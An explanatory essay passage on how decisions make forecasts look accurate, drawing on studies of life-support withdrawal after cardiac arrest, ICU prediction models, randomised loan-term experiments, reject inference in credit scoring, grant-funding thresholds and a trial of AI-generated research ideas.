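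They matched patients one to one on a propensity score, the estimated probability of withdrawal given facts such as age and the length of the resuscitation. Matched patients also had the same number of poor signs from the 2021 European guidelines, such as missing reflexes and certain EEG patterns. The guidelines treat two or more of these signs as predicting a poor outcome. A good outcome meant being able to manage basic daily activities independently after six months.

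| Patients compared | Matched pairs | Good outcome after withdrawal | Good outcome with continued care | Severe disability with continued care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more poor signs, Korea | 133 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Two or more poor signs, Italy | 69 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Any number of signs, Korea | 298 | 1 | 55 | 41 |
| Any number of signs, Italy | 166 | 0 | 43 | 37 |

Among patients with two or more poor signs, nobody had a good outcome, whether or not treatment continued. Withdrawal did affect survival, because 15% of the Korean patients and 25% of the Italian ones survived with severe disability, while all their matched partners died. But it does not seem to have prevented any good outcomes. Lagebrant and colleagues call the risk of a self-fulfilling prophecy in this group negligible.

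Good outcomes were much more common among matched controls with an indeterminate prognosis, meaning no more than one poor sign. The paper's abstract reports a rate of 18% to 26% for this group, but those percentages are of all the matched controls, including those with two or more signs, none of whom had a good outcome. Dividing by only the controls with an indeterminate prognosis, 148 in Korea and 94 in Italy, gives rates of about 37% and 46%. After reweighting the controls to resemble the full withdrawn group, Lagebrant and colleagues estimated that 17% to 18% of all the withdrawn patients, or between 85 and 88 people, would have had a good outcome with continued care.

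That estimate depends on the matching. Doctors in the trials may have had reasons for withdrawal that the data don't include, and the Italian data had no information on other illnesses. The researchers found Korean matches for only 60% of the withdrawn patients and Italian matches for 33%. In the comparison with any number of signs, the withdrawn patients typically had results for four of the guideline tests, while the Korean controls typically had results for two. Some controls may therefore have had poor signs that nobody looked for, which would make the real gap larger, if anything.

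Another finding in the same paper seems to point the other way. Lagebrant and colleagues also matched all eligible patients, including those whose treatment was never withdrawn, and 31% to 32% had a good outcome both where withdrawal was common and where it was rare. If withdrawal prevents recoveries, hospitals that practise it should have a lower recovery rate. But 88 lost recoveries among the 2,768 eligible trial patients would lower the rate by only about three percentage points, and differences in care between countries could easily hide a gap of that size.

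Goetze and colleagues' German patients support the reassuring half of the result. By the end of the second week, 16 of them had two or more poor signs, and none of the 16 had a good outcome. With so few patients, the true recovery rate could still be as high as one in five. The treating doctors also knew the test results, so they may have held back other care later.

The German study excluded 39 patients from whom doctors had withdrawn life support early. Goetze and colleagues compared these patients' test results with those of the other patients. The excluded patients looked at least as badly injured as those who did poorly with continued care. Of the excluded patients, 48% had no brain response to nerve stimulation, compared with 7% of the patients with poor outcomes and none of those with good ones. If the tests mean the same thing in both groups, this suggests that these hospitals rarely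 withdrew treatment from people likely to recover.

### Looking at the brain instead of the death

Withdrawing life support largely determines when a patient dies, but it does not change the brain injury the cardiac arrest has already caused, which a pathologist can measure after death. In *Hypoxic-Ischemic Encephalopathy Evaluated by Brain Autopsy and Neuroprognostication After Cardiac Arrest*, Endisch, Westhall and colleagues (2020) used autopsies from 187 patients at three centres to look for evidence of self-fulfilling prophecies. They compared the damage in each brain with scans, EEGs, nerve tests and blood tests done before death. If a patient had a very poor test result but a nearly intact brain, the test may have been wrong, even though the patient died as predicted.

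A larger autopsy study shows that death is a poor measure of brain damage. In *Duration of resuscitation, regain of consciousness and histopathological severity of hypoxic-ischemic encephalopathy*, Endisch, Millard and colleagues (2025) examined 319 brains at a Berlin hospital and graded each region by the share of neurons that had died. In 69 of these patients, restarting the circulation had taken more than 20 minutes, which doctors usually regard as a bad sign. Yet in 45 of the 69, fewer than 30% of the neurons in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, had died.

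This doesn't mean that those 45 patients would have recovered. Of the 47 patients with no such damage in the neocortex, 30 never regained consciousness, and 18 of these 30 died of heart problems. But among the patients who regained consciousness before they died and had no second cardiac arrest in intensive care, none had lost more than 60% of the neurons in the neocortex. An autopsy can therefore support a pessimistic forecast about the brain more firmly than it can refute one.

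Patients who have autopsies are also unusual. In the Berlin study, 19% had regained consciousness before death, compared with 4% in another study of patients who died after cardiac arrest. Endisch and colleagues suggest that doctors may request an autopsy more often when a death is unexpected. If so, autopsy studies will contain too many patients with mild damage, so researchers can't use them directly to estimate how many withdrawals were mistaken.

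A study's result can depend on whether it measures survival or the severity of brain damage. Preuß, Multmeier and colleagues (2024), in *Survival, but not the severity of hypoxic–ischemic encephalopathy*, found that patients with higher blood pressure after a cardiac arrest were more likely to survive, but found no association between blood pressure and the severity of brain damage. A researcher with only the survival data might have concluded that higher blood pressure protects the brain.

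### Treating withdrawal as missing information

A researcher can also treat withdrawal of life support as censoring, which means following the patient only up to that point and not counting the death as a failure to recover. Suppose 20 of 100 comatose patients wake up in the first week, and doctors then withdraw life support from 40. Of the 40 who remain, 10 wake up in the second week. Counting every withdrawn patient as someone who would never have woken gives a recovery rate of 30%. A censoring model instead assumes that the withdrawn patients would have woken at the same rate as those who remained, one in four. That adds 10 recoveries and raises the rate to 40%.

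The assumption is probably too optimistic, because doctors withdrew treatment from the patients who looked worst. In this example the true figure is likely between 30% and 40%. A better model compares patients whose treatment was withdrawn only with treated patients who had similar test results, but it will still be wrong if doctors knew something important that the data don't include. It also can't help with a test result after which doctors always withdraw treatment, because there are no treated patients to compare.

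### The same route with a prediction model

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how software could create the same problem. Its hypothetical example concerns ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. ECMO is scarce and often causes complications, so a hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital refuses ECMO, and the patient dies. Later patients like this one are also refused ECMO and die, and when developers update the model with the new records, its estimate for the group falls to 0%.

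Suppose ECMO machines improve, so that 30% of these patients would now survive with the treatment. A doctor deciding case by case might try the new machine on a few of them and discover this, but an agent that always applies the 10% rule never would.

The rule also wrongly equates a poor prognosis with a small benefit. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that ECMO may be futile for a patient with end-stage heart failure who can't have a heart transplant, but may help another patient with the same risk of death. Suppose one patient has a 9% chance of survival with ECMO and none without it, while a second has a 60% chance with it and 58% without. Under the rule, the second patient gets ECMO and the first doesn't, even though it would raise the first patient's chance of survival by nine percentage points and the second's by only two.

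### When treatment makes a good warning look false

Balcarcel and colleagues' second hypothetical example is a self-defeating prediction, like those of the heart attack model above. A model predicts that a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays up. When the hospital later evaluates the model, the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

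Suppose a hospital receives 100 of these warnings. Without treatment, 60 of the patients would have developed low blood pressure, but treatment prevents it in 45 of them, so the hospital records 15 cases. Another hospital has a much worse model. Only 15 of its 100 flagged patients would have developed low blood pressure untreated, and treatment doesn't help any of them, so this hospital also records 15 cases. For both models, 85% of the warnings seem to be false alarms.

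Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's recommendations. They suggest that when clinicians usually do, apparently poor accuracy may be a sign of success. This measurement can stop a hospital from abandoning a useful model too quickly, but it can't distinguish the two hospitals here, because both treated every patient the model flagged. Distinguishing them would require knowing how well the treatment works in patients like these.

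### Which outcomes can reveal a mistaken triage decision

Deaths after a hospital refuses or withdraws treatment can't reveal a mistake, and neither can any figure calculated from them, such as the share of poor prognoses that came true.

Survival after a refusal is more informative. One of the 497 patients in Lagebrant and colleagues' withdrawn group had a good outcome, so that patient's prognosis was clearly wrong. Similarly, if a triage agent refuses someone intensive care because it expects her to die, and she lives, the hospital knows the forecast was wrong. But she survived without intensive care, whereas when a refusal causes a death, the forecast looks correct. A hospital that audits an agent's refusals by looking for unexpected survivors will therefore find the mistakes that did the least harm.

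The outcomes of treated patients can reveal that an agent's forecasts were too optimistic, for example if it admits people to intensive care because it expects them to live and many die there. These deaths can't show whether the agent was right to refuse other patients. They also don't show that admission was a mistake, since a treatment that raises the chance of survival from 10% to 40% is worth having even though most patients still die.

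A hospital can discover some mistakes by waiting before it acts. Of the German patients who recovered, five had exactly one poor sign in the first week, and four of those five had none in the second. A doctor who repeated the tests would have seen the prognosis improve while the patient was still alive. Waiting uses beds and may prolong suffering, and it isn't possible for someone who needs ECMO today.

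Autopsy can help check a forecast about an existing injury, such as brain damage after a cardiac arrest, but it helps much less with a forecast about how the patient would have responded to treatment. An autopsy of a patient who was denied ECMO may show badly damaged lungs, but it can't show whether they would have healed with two weeks on the machine.

Comparing similar patients at hospitals that make different decisions comes closest to showing what a patient lost by being refused care. Lagebrant and colleagues could make their comparison only because Korean and Italian doctors continued treatment where doctors elsewhere would have stopped. If every hospital used the same triage agent with the same threshold, there would be no such patients to compare.

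## Credit limits and loan terms that change default

A lender can test how loan terms affect default by giving randomly chosen borrowers a lower interest rate and seeing who repays, whereas a hospital can't withdraw life support at random to test its prognoses. Several lenders have run such experiments, and the results show that loan terms can change default. The size of the effect varies widely between experiments, and for credit limits the direction varies too.

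### An accurate forecast that caused 40 defaults

Suppose a lender has 1,000 borrowers, of whom 100 will default if charged 20% interest a year and 140 will default if charged 30%. An agent charges everyone 30% and forecasts a default rate of 14%. Its forecast is perfectly calibrated, but charging 30% rather than 20% caused 40 of the defaults. An agent that charged 20% and forecast 10% would have been just as well calibrated, so the lender can't use calibration to choose between the two agents.

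Pricing can also make an agent seem better at telling borrowers apart. Suppose the agent arbitrarily labels half of the 1,000 borrowers as risky and charges only that half the higher rate. The two halves were equally risky before pricing, but because of the higher rate, 70 of the "risky" borrowers default, compared with 50 of the others. AUC is then about 0.55, so an evaluator would credit the agent with a little skill that it doesn't have.

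The lender can't detect the problem from its profit either. If each borrower owes $1,000 for a year and defaulters repay nothing, the lender makes $80,000 at the lower rate and $118,000 at the higher one, so it might keep the higher rate even if it knew about the 40 defaults.

### Four routes from a lending decision to default

| Channel | How it works | Effect on default |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment burden | A higher rate or a larger debt makes the payments harder to afford | Raises it |
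| Cash | A higher limit helps a borrower through a bad month, but using it adds to the debt | Lowers it at first, may raise it later |
| Incentive to repay | A high rate makes repaying less worthwhile, while the promise of cheap credit later makes it more so | Either way |
| Selection | Poor terms may put off people with better options, and people who expect trouble may be keenest to borrow | Usually raises it |

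Unlike burden, cash and incentive, which change what a given borrower does, selection changes who borrows. If a lender raises its rate and careful customers go elsewhere, the default rate on its loans will rise even if the new rate has no effect on anyone who stays. The example above excludes selection because it uses the same 1,000 borrowers at both rates.

### Separating selection from the effect of the rate

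Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, worked with a South African company that made small, short loans, typically at about 200% a year. The company mailed offers to 57,533 former clients with good repayment records. The experiment randomised three interest rates:

- The **offer rate** appeared in the letter.
- The **contract rate** was the one the borrower actually paid. The company revealed it only after approving the loan, and in 41% of cases it was lower than the offer rate.
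- The **future rate** applied to later loans. The company told 47% of clients that they would keep their contract rate on new loans for a year if they stayed in good standing.

Loan officers decided whom to approve and how much to lend before they saw the experimental rates. If two groups accepted offers at different rates but paid the same contract rate, any difference in default must come from selection. If they accepted offers at the same rate but paid different contract rates, the difference comes from both the repayment burden and the incentive to repay. The promise about future loans isolates the incentive because it doesn't change the payments on the current loan.

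Of the clients who received a letter, 4,348 took out a loan. The promise of cheaper future loans reduced default by 13% to 21%, depending on how Karlan and Zinman measured it. For example, about 12% of accounts went into collection, and the promise lowered that share by 2.5 percentage points. The contract rate had a weaker effect. Only one of eight estimates was even marginally significant, and it implied 3% fewer months in arrears for each percentage point off the monthly rate. Higher offer rates were associated with more default in all eight estimates, but none of these was statistically significant.

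The finding of only weak evidence for selection may not apply to new customers, since the company already knew these clients and had chosen those who repaid. Karlan and Zinman also note that two kinds of selection could have cancelled each other out.

The incentive result matters for any agent that rewards the customers it rates highly. If the agent promises them cheaper credit next year, they will default less this year, and its forecasts about them will look more accurate than they were.

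### A large experiment with Mexican credit cards

*Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) analyses an experiment on 144,000 holders of a card for people with little or no credit history. From March 2007 to May 2009, the bank randomly assigned each cardholder one of four interest rates (15%, 25%, 35% or 45%) and a minimum monthly payment of 5% or 10% of the balance. It didn't tell customers about the study, and it hid their terms from the department that set credit limits.

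Among customers with the 45% interest rate and the lower minimum payment, 19% defaulted within 26 months. Cutting the interest rate to 15% lowered default by 2.5 percentage points. So of the roughly 190 defaults per 1,000 customers at the 45% rate, about 165 would presumably have happened at 15% too.

The newest customers, who had held the card for 6 to 11 months, defaulted twice as often as the longest-standing customers, but the interest rate made no detectable difference to how often they defaulted. Castellanos and colleagues suggest that these newer customers valued the card more because they had fewer other sources of credit. A lender knows least about such customers, so its forecasts for them are probably poor, but its interest rate doesn't seem to make those forecasts come true.

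The cut from 45% to 15% reduced default by about 1 percentage point over 18 months, much less than experts expected. Mexican regulators predicted on average a fall of 8.6 points, and respondents on a forecasting platform for social scientists predicted 5.

Doubling the minimum payment made no clear difference for eight months, but by the end of the experiment it had raised default by 0.8 percentage points. The bank then returned everyone to the same terms. By the end of 2014, customers who had faced the higher minimum had defaulted about one percentage point less than the others, though this was only borderline significant (p = 0.054). Castellanos and colleagues think the larger payments strained customers who were short of cash but left the rest with less debt. After 26 months, a lender would have concluded that the higher minimum increased default, but after seven years it would have concluded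 that the higher minimum probably reduced it.

Other events can hide effects of this size. The researchers used mass layoffs to estimate that losing a formal job raises the chance of default by 7.6 percentage points over 18 months, about seven times the effect of the interest rate cut. If an extra 14 in every 100 customers lost their jobs, default would rise by about as much as the rate cut had lowered it. A lender that only compared default before and after a rate change could wrongly attribute the effects of a strong labour market or a recession to its agent.

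A default that the terms helped cause can also affect the borrower's later applications. Castellanos and colleagues estimate that defaulting on the card lowered the chance of having a new loan a year later by 65 percentage points. The credit bureau data they used recorded defaults but not interest rates, so another lender relying on the same data couldn't tell that a high rate had contributed to the default.

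### Why the estimates differ

Economists compare such results by elasticity, the percentage change in default for each 1% change in the interest rate. In the Mexican experiment, the elasticity was 0.20. Castellanos and colleagues put the 2009 South African result at 0.27, but they also cite studies with elasticities of 0.01, 1.8 and 2.2.

In the example of 1,000 borrowers, the rate rises by half, from 20% to 30%. An elasticity of 0.01 would mean less than one extra default, 0.20 would mean 10, and 2.2 would mean 110. With 110 extra defaults, the lender would make $27,000 at the higher rate, compared with $80,000 at the lower one. So even a lender that cares only about profit needs to know how many defaults its pricing causes.

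Castellanos and colleagues suggest that some of the variation may reflect how long borrowers had been with their lender. The starting default rate also matters. The 1.8 comes from Karlan and Zinman's later study of Compartamos, a Mexican microlender where less than 1% of borrowers default, so a large percentage change involves few people.

The studies also disagree about which channel matters most. In Mexico, each extra 1,000 pesos of required payments was associated with a rise in default of 0.36 percentage points if it came from a higher interest rate and 0.51 if it came from a higher minimum payment. Job loss had a similar effect per peso of lost income. Castellanos and colleagues take this as a sign that default depends on how much cash the borrower has left, whatever the reason.

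*Forbearance vs. Interest Rates* (Aydın, 2024) reports a randomised debt relief experiment that points more towards incentives. Cutting the interest rate reduced missed payments more than other kinds of relief, even though it lowered the payments themselves the least. Borrowers also responded to future payments, whether or not they were short of cash. If incentives had dominated in Mexico, a peso of interest should have mattered more than a peso of minimum payment, because interest is a cost and a minimum payment mostly reduces the borrower's own debt. The Mexican estimates point slightly the other way, but they are too imprecise to settle this.

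### When a higher limit helps and when it hurts

Borrowers tend to use a higher limit gradually. In *Consumption Response to Credit Expansions* (Aydın, 2022), a bank in Turkey randomised limit increases among 45,307 preapproved customers. The average increase was $1,600, or 145% of average monthly income. For each extra dollar of limit, customers borrowed and spent 11 cents in the first quarter and 28 cents by the third year. Any extra default from this debt might therefore take years to appear.

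Fu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the villain*, measured missed payments directly. In April 2016, a Chinese online platform for small, expensive "cash loans" permanently raised some customers' limits by more than 2,000 yuan on average, about twice its typical loan. This made customers 5.7 percentage points more likely to have a loan at least 60 days overdue. The increase was 8.1 points for customers who had bought no financial education products in the previous year, while the estimate for those who had bought some was a decrease of 2.7 points.

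This evidence is weaker than a fully randomised trial, because the platform selected the customers and the researchers then dropped observations at random to remove differences between the groups. The split by financial education also doesn't prove that education caused the difference, since people who pay for it may already be more careful.

Lenders generally raise limits for people they expect to repay. The higher limit may lead a customer to miss payments, which makes the forecast look too optimistic, or the extra cash may help the customer avoid missing a payment, which makes the forecast look better than it was. The same policy could have both effects within one group of customers.

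Selection adds to the difficulty when customers can refuse an increase. Canadian banks must get a customer's consent each time, but regulators found that one large bank had not done so properly. In *Adverse Selection and Learning in Consumer Credit Markets*, Cui and Smith (2026) used this difference to compare customers who chose a higher limit with customers who got one automatically. Those who chose it saw a 4.6% larger increase in past-due payments, and their lenders wrote off 1.7% more. This is clearer evidence of selection than the South African experiment provided, though it assumes that customers of the two kinds of bank would otherwise have followed similar trends. An agent that offered the same increases at both kinds of bank would have a worse record where customers had to consent, even if its decisions were equally good.

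### When software sets the limit and the price

The Chinese platform's software already worked much like a decision agent in 2016. It scored applicants, set their credit limits and calculated their interest rates from the score, usually in less than a day. The Turkish bank also chose customers for limit increases automatically. According to Aydın's appendix, it weighed expected revenue against the risk of default and then removed customers with poor risk scores or past delinquency. Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues (2024) use reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the rewards its actions earn, to adjust credit limits.

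If the interest rate depends only on the score, borrowers with the same score all get the same rate, so the lender can't separate the effect of the rate from the risk that the score measures. Outsiders may know even less. The Chinese platform, for example, refused to disclose its interest rates to Fu and colleagues.

Randomising the rate solves this, but only if the lender records what it charged. The Mexican bank kept a ninth group of customers who weren't assigned any of the experiment's eight sets of terms. This group might have shown how those terms compared with the bank's usual practice, but Castellanos and colleagues couldn't use it because they had no record of its interest rates and its marketing may have differed.

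Such a test doesn't need to be very large. A formula in *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) gives a minimum of about 507 borrowers at each rate to detect the difference between 10% and 14% default. A test of that size would still miss the difference about half the time, and doubling it would raise the chance of detection to roughly 80%.

### Guessing how refused applicants would have repaid

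Lenders have put much of their effort into a different gap in their data, the missing repayment records of people they refused (an example of selective labels). *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, 2019) describes reject inference as techniques that assign outcomes to these applicants. One technique, self-learning, trains a model on accepted applicants and uses it to predict whether refused applicants would have repaid. It then adds some of those predictions to the data as if they were real outcomes and retrains the model.

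Suppose a lender accepts 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 60 of them default. Its model predicts that 80 of the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted. In fact 140 would have, because loan officers had refused many of them for a reason missing from the data, such as an employer they couldn't confirm. If the lender adds the model's predictions to the training data, the next model will learn the same error, and testing it on accepted applicants won't reveal the problem.

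Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, propose a version of self-learning that infers outcomes only for selected refused applicants, but they conclude that reject inference has "modest potential" to improve credit scoring models. They find that correcting for the missing applicants when evaluating a model is much more promising.

A lender can learn whether people it normally refuses would repay by lending to a random sample of them. In *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2010), a South African lender encouraged its loan officers to approve randomly selected applications that had narrowly failed. The researchers found some evidence that these loans were profitable, and the borrowers benefited on a wide range of economic and well-being measures. The lender's cut-off may therefore have been too strict, which its existing records could not have shown.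 The experiment provides little evidence about applicants far below the cut-off.

Reject inference estimates what a refused applicant would have done with a loan. It doesn't measure the effect of the loan terms, which is the difference between what the same person would do at one rate and at another. Fybish and Susnjak list that effect as a separate feedback loop.

Suppose a lender charges its riskier borrowers 30% interest, and 14% of them default. It infers that 14% of the similar applicants it refused would also have defaulted, which is correct for loans at 30% interest. But at 20% interest, only 10% of them would have defaulted. If the lender refuses everyone with a predicted risk above 12%, it will turn away people who would have qualified at the lower rate. Accepting some of them at random wouldn't reveal this unless the lender also varied the interest rate.

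## Research bets that help themselves succeed

A research funder often has more influence over outcomes than a lender does, because a project without money or staff may never happen. A higher interest rate may cause some extra defaults, but most borrowers would have repaid at either rate. The funder also has to decide what counts as success, which is harder for research than for a loan.

Suppose two methods are equally promising, and each serious attempt to make either one work has a 20% chance of success. An agent in charge of a laboratory's budget picks one at random. The laboratory funds five attempts at that method, while the other gets only one. If the attempts are independent, the chosen method has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of working, compared with 20% for the other. Over many such pairs, the agent's choices would succeed more than three times as often as the methods it passed over,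 even though it chose at random.

Persistence is only one of the advantages. Money pays for larger experiments, and a high-priority project tends to attract the best staff. When the results come out, the organisation's reputation brings readers, some of whom cite the work. A first grant may also help the team win a second.

Some of these advantages improve the research itself. If four extra attempts produce a method that works, the funder has caused a real success, even though it showed no skill in choosing. Other advantages raise measures of success, such as citations or further grants, without improving the work. An agent judged on citations gets credit for both kinds of advantage.

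Sociologists call this pattern cumulative advantage, where early success raises the chance of later success. Merton, who also coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy", named the scientific version the "Matthew effect" in 1968. He thought that eminent scientists get more credit for work of the same quality and also attract resources that let them do better work (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, *Matthew: Effect or Fable?*, 2012). This is hard to prove because better scientists have more early success anyway.

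### Giving out early success at random

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got around this difficulty by running the same competition several times. On their Music Lab website, 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers split this group at random into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts that started at zero.

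The experiment measured a song's quality by its downloads among people who couldn't see the download counts. In all eight worlds, visible counts made the popular songs more popular and the unpopular ones less so. They also made success harder to predict, since the same song could do well in one world and poorly in another. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment that listed the songs in order of popularity. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

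So even a forecaster that knew the quality of every song would have made many mistakes. If it could also have chosen which songs to put at the top of the list, it would probably have made fewer, because its choices would have caused some of the hits.

Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested this more directly by reversing the popularity ranking, so that new participants saw the least popular songs as the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs eventually recovered, and the reversal reduced total downloads. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such a recovery can happen when some people ignore the crowd and choose what is best, which gives others a reason to do the same.

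Quality probably limits success more in research than it did in Music Lab, because a researcher who adopts a bad method may find out when it fails. But this check applies mainly to whether a method works. Citations are more like Music Lab downloads, since people can cite a paper without testing its claims.

Early success also helps outside an artificial market. Van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues (2014, *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics*) gave early success to randomly chosen recipients on Kickstarter, the review site Epinions, Wikipedia and the petition site Change.org (Healy, 2014, *Success breeds success up to a point*). This help generally led to more success, but doubling it did not double the later success (University College London, 2014, *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find*). It also made more difference to people who had started with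 very little.

The effect on petitions was not statistically significant in that study. *Success breeds success in collective political behavior* (Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues, 2016) repeated the test with 400 petitions and found that early signatures attracted more signatures, but the effect was small.

These experiments don't always separate better work from better recognition. In *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, Restivo and van de Rijt (2012) gave awards to randomly chosen Wikipedia editors from the most productive 1%. The winners' productivity rose by 60% compared with the control group, and they were six times more likely to receive further awards from other editors. They earned some of that recognition by working more, but someone who judged the original selection by these later awards would wrongly conclude that the researchers were good at spotting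 talent.

### Applicants just above and below a grant threshold

Funders rarely award grants at random, but a strict cut-off can make the outcome nearly random for applicants close to it. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied a Dutch programme that gives recent PhDs €250,000 if their review scores are above a threshold. They compared the two lowest-ranked winners with the two highest-ranked losers across many competitions. These applicants had nearly identical scores, so luck largely determined which of them won.

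| Later result | Just below the threshold | Just above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Over eight years, the narrow winners also received more than twice as much in later grants as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000 that doesn't include the original €250,000.

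The grant had no visible effect on research output. Higher-ranked applicants had more publications and citations both before and after the competition, but neither measure jumped at the threshold. A funder that judged its choices by how many recipients won another grant would therefore have seen a success it had largely created itself. Citations would have been a fairer measure here.

Part of the gap arose because some losers stopped applying. Among those who applied for a mid-career grant, about 25% of the narrow losers and 44% of the narrow winners succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners but still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of them would have won a grant, closing only about five points of the 16-point gap. This estimate is rough because the losers who gave up may have differed from those who applied. Bol and colleagues suggest that the first grant may have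 impressed reviewers or given winners the money and time to write better proposals.

A larger replication found a much smaller effect. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (Traag, Brady and colleagues, 2025) analysed 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and North America. Among all early-career applicants, 26% of those who won a grant later won another, compared with 15% of those who didn't. Among those close to the funding threshold, the figures were 20% and 18%, and the researchers estimated a probability of about 9% that the grant had no benefit. So most of the 11-point gap seems to come from differences between the applicants rather than from the first grant.

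Traag and colleagues also disagree that reviewers favour previous winners, and attribute the remaining effect mainly to winners applying more often. Most of the programmes they studied had no strict cut-off, so their comparison needs stronger assumptions than the Dutch one, and it misses grants from other funders.

The overall results of a British study, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (2026), match the Dutch ones. Early-career grants led to more research income but no other difference in academic output. Among women, however, the winners' citations improved more than those of unsuccessful applicants. A grant may therefore improve the work or its visibility for some groups even when there is no such effect on average.

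### Extra citations for papers already written

A funder's prestige can raise citations without changing the research. Azoulay and colleagues tested this on scientists appointed as investigators by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American research funder. The appointment brings both prestige and money, so they counted new citations only to papers published before it, which the money could not have improved. They matched each paper with a very similar one by a scientist who had been a close contender for the appointment.

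Citations rose 12% above the expected level after the appointment, according to MDedge's *Researcher status affects paper popularity, study suggests*. The increase was short-lived and mostly affected papers published shortly before the appointment. It was larger when readers had less evidence of a paper's quality, for example when the paper was in a new field or a less prominent journal. The effect looked considerably larger when the researchers adjusted for the scientist's quality but not each paper's. An evaluator who compares funded and unfunded researchers without comparing individual papers could therefore overestimate how much prestige matters.

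This was not a randomised experiment, so the institute may have noticed promise that the matching missed. Later work by the new investigators could also have led readers back to their older papers.

A 12% increase in citations can still matter if the funder counts only papers above some threshold as successes. Suppose the threshold is 50 citations, and in a portfolio of 100 papers, 20 would have received 60 citations each, 30 would have received 45, and 50 would have received 10. With 12% more citations, the papers that would have had 45 now have just over 50, and the share of papers counted as successes rises from 20% to 50%.

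### Rejected applicants who later do better

Some evidence suggests that rejection may instead help researchers succeed. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, compared young scientists who narrowly missed a grant from the US National Institutes of Health with others who narrowly won one. Those who missed and kept going later published work with more impact than the winners did. If rejection makes researchers better, for example by teaching them something or making them try harder, then a funder's rejected applicants could outperform those it funded even if it chose well.

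The comparison includes only researchers who kept going. Less determined researchers may give up after a rejection, which would raise the remaining group's average even if nobody had improved. Wang and colleagues tested this possibility by removing the winners with the weakest later records until the same share remained in both groups, and the near misses still did better.

That check can fail when winners and losers have different reasons for continuing. Suppose there are 100 narrow winners and 100 narrow losers, and each group has 20 strong researchers and 80 ordinary ones. Of the strong researchers' papers, 20% become highly cited, compared with 10% of the ordinary researchers' papers. Half of the winners apply again, regardless of ability, which leaves 10 strong and 40 ordinary researchers with an average of 12%. Only 25 losers apply again, 20 strong and 5 ordinary, and their average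 is 18%. Removing the 25 weakest winners leaves 10 strong and 15 ordinary researchers, and raises the winners' average only to 14%. The losers still look better, even though rejection didn't change anyone's ability.

Traag and colleagues found signs of this in their own data. Among applicants who came back for a second grant, the narrow losers had a higher citation rate than the narrow winners. But the losers' papers from before the rejection also tended to be cited more, and the rejection can't have improved those. Among all applicants, including those who didn't apply again, narrow winners and losers had similar citation rates. This makes the survivor explanation more likely, though it doesn't rule out some benefit from failure for the people who persist.

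### Research ideas assigned at random

The grant studies follow people, but an agent that chooses research also has to judge ideas. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well judgments of ideas hold up once someone does the research. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea within that person's preferred topics. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models.

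The researchers didn't know where their idea came from, and they could change experimental details but not the proposed method. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and wrote a short paper. The study paid them by the hour and covered their computing costs. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, scored the papers and the code. This design prevents an idea from getting more money, patience or prestige because somebody believed in it.

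Other experts had already scored the same ideas on paper in an earlier study. The table gives average scores out of 10.

| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

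The AI ideas scored significantly higher beforehand on all four measures, but their scores fell significantly more. Afterwards they scored lower on every measure, though with only 43 projects these differences could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but not that they were worse.

One reason for the change is that reviewers of an untested idea must guess how its experiments will turn out. One reviewer wrote that an AI idea would deserve acceptance at any conference if its experiments succeeded. A smaller reason is that some plans were impractical. Six AI ideas proposed human evaluations that the researchers replaced with automatic ones, but excluding these six did not change the main result. People also spent less time on AI ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for the other group, although reviewers rated the code and faithfulness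 to the original idea about equally in both groups.

The result most relevant to an agent that chooses research projects may be one in the appendix. In most cases, an idea's score before the work was only weakly related to its score afterwards, and AI ideas rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated somewhat less exciting later. A funder who had chosen among these ideas by their early scores would have gained little. In an ordinary funding programme, nobody would have discovered this, because the low-scoring ideas would never have become projects.

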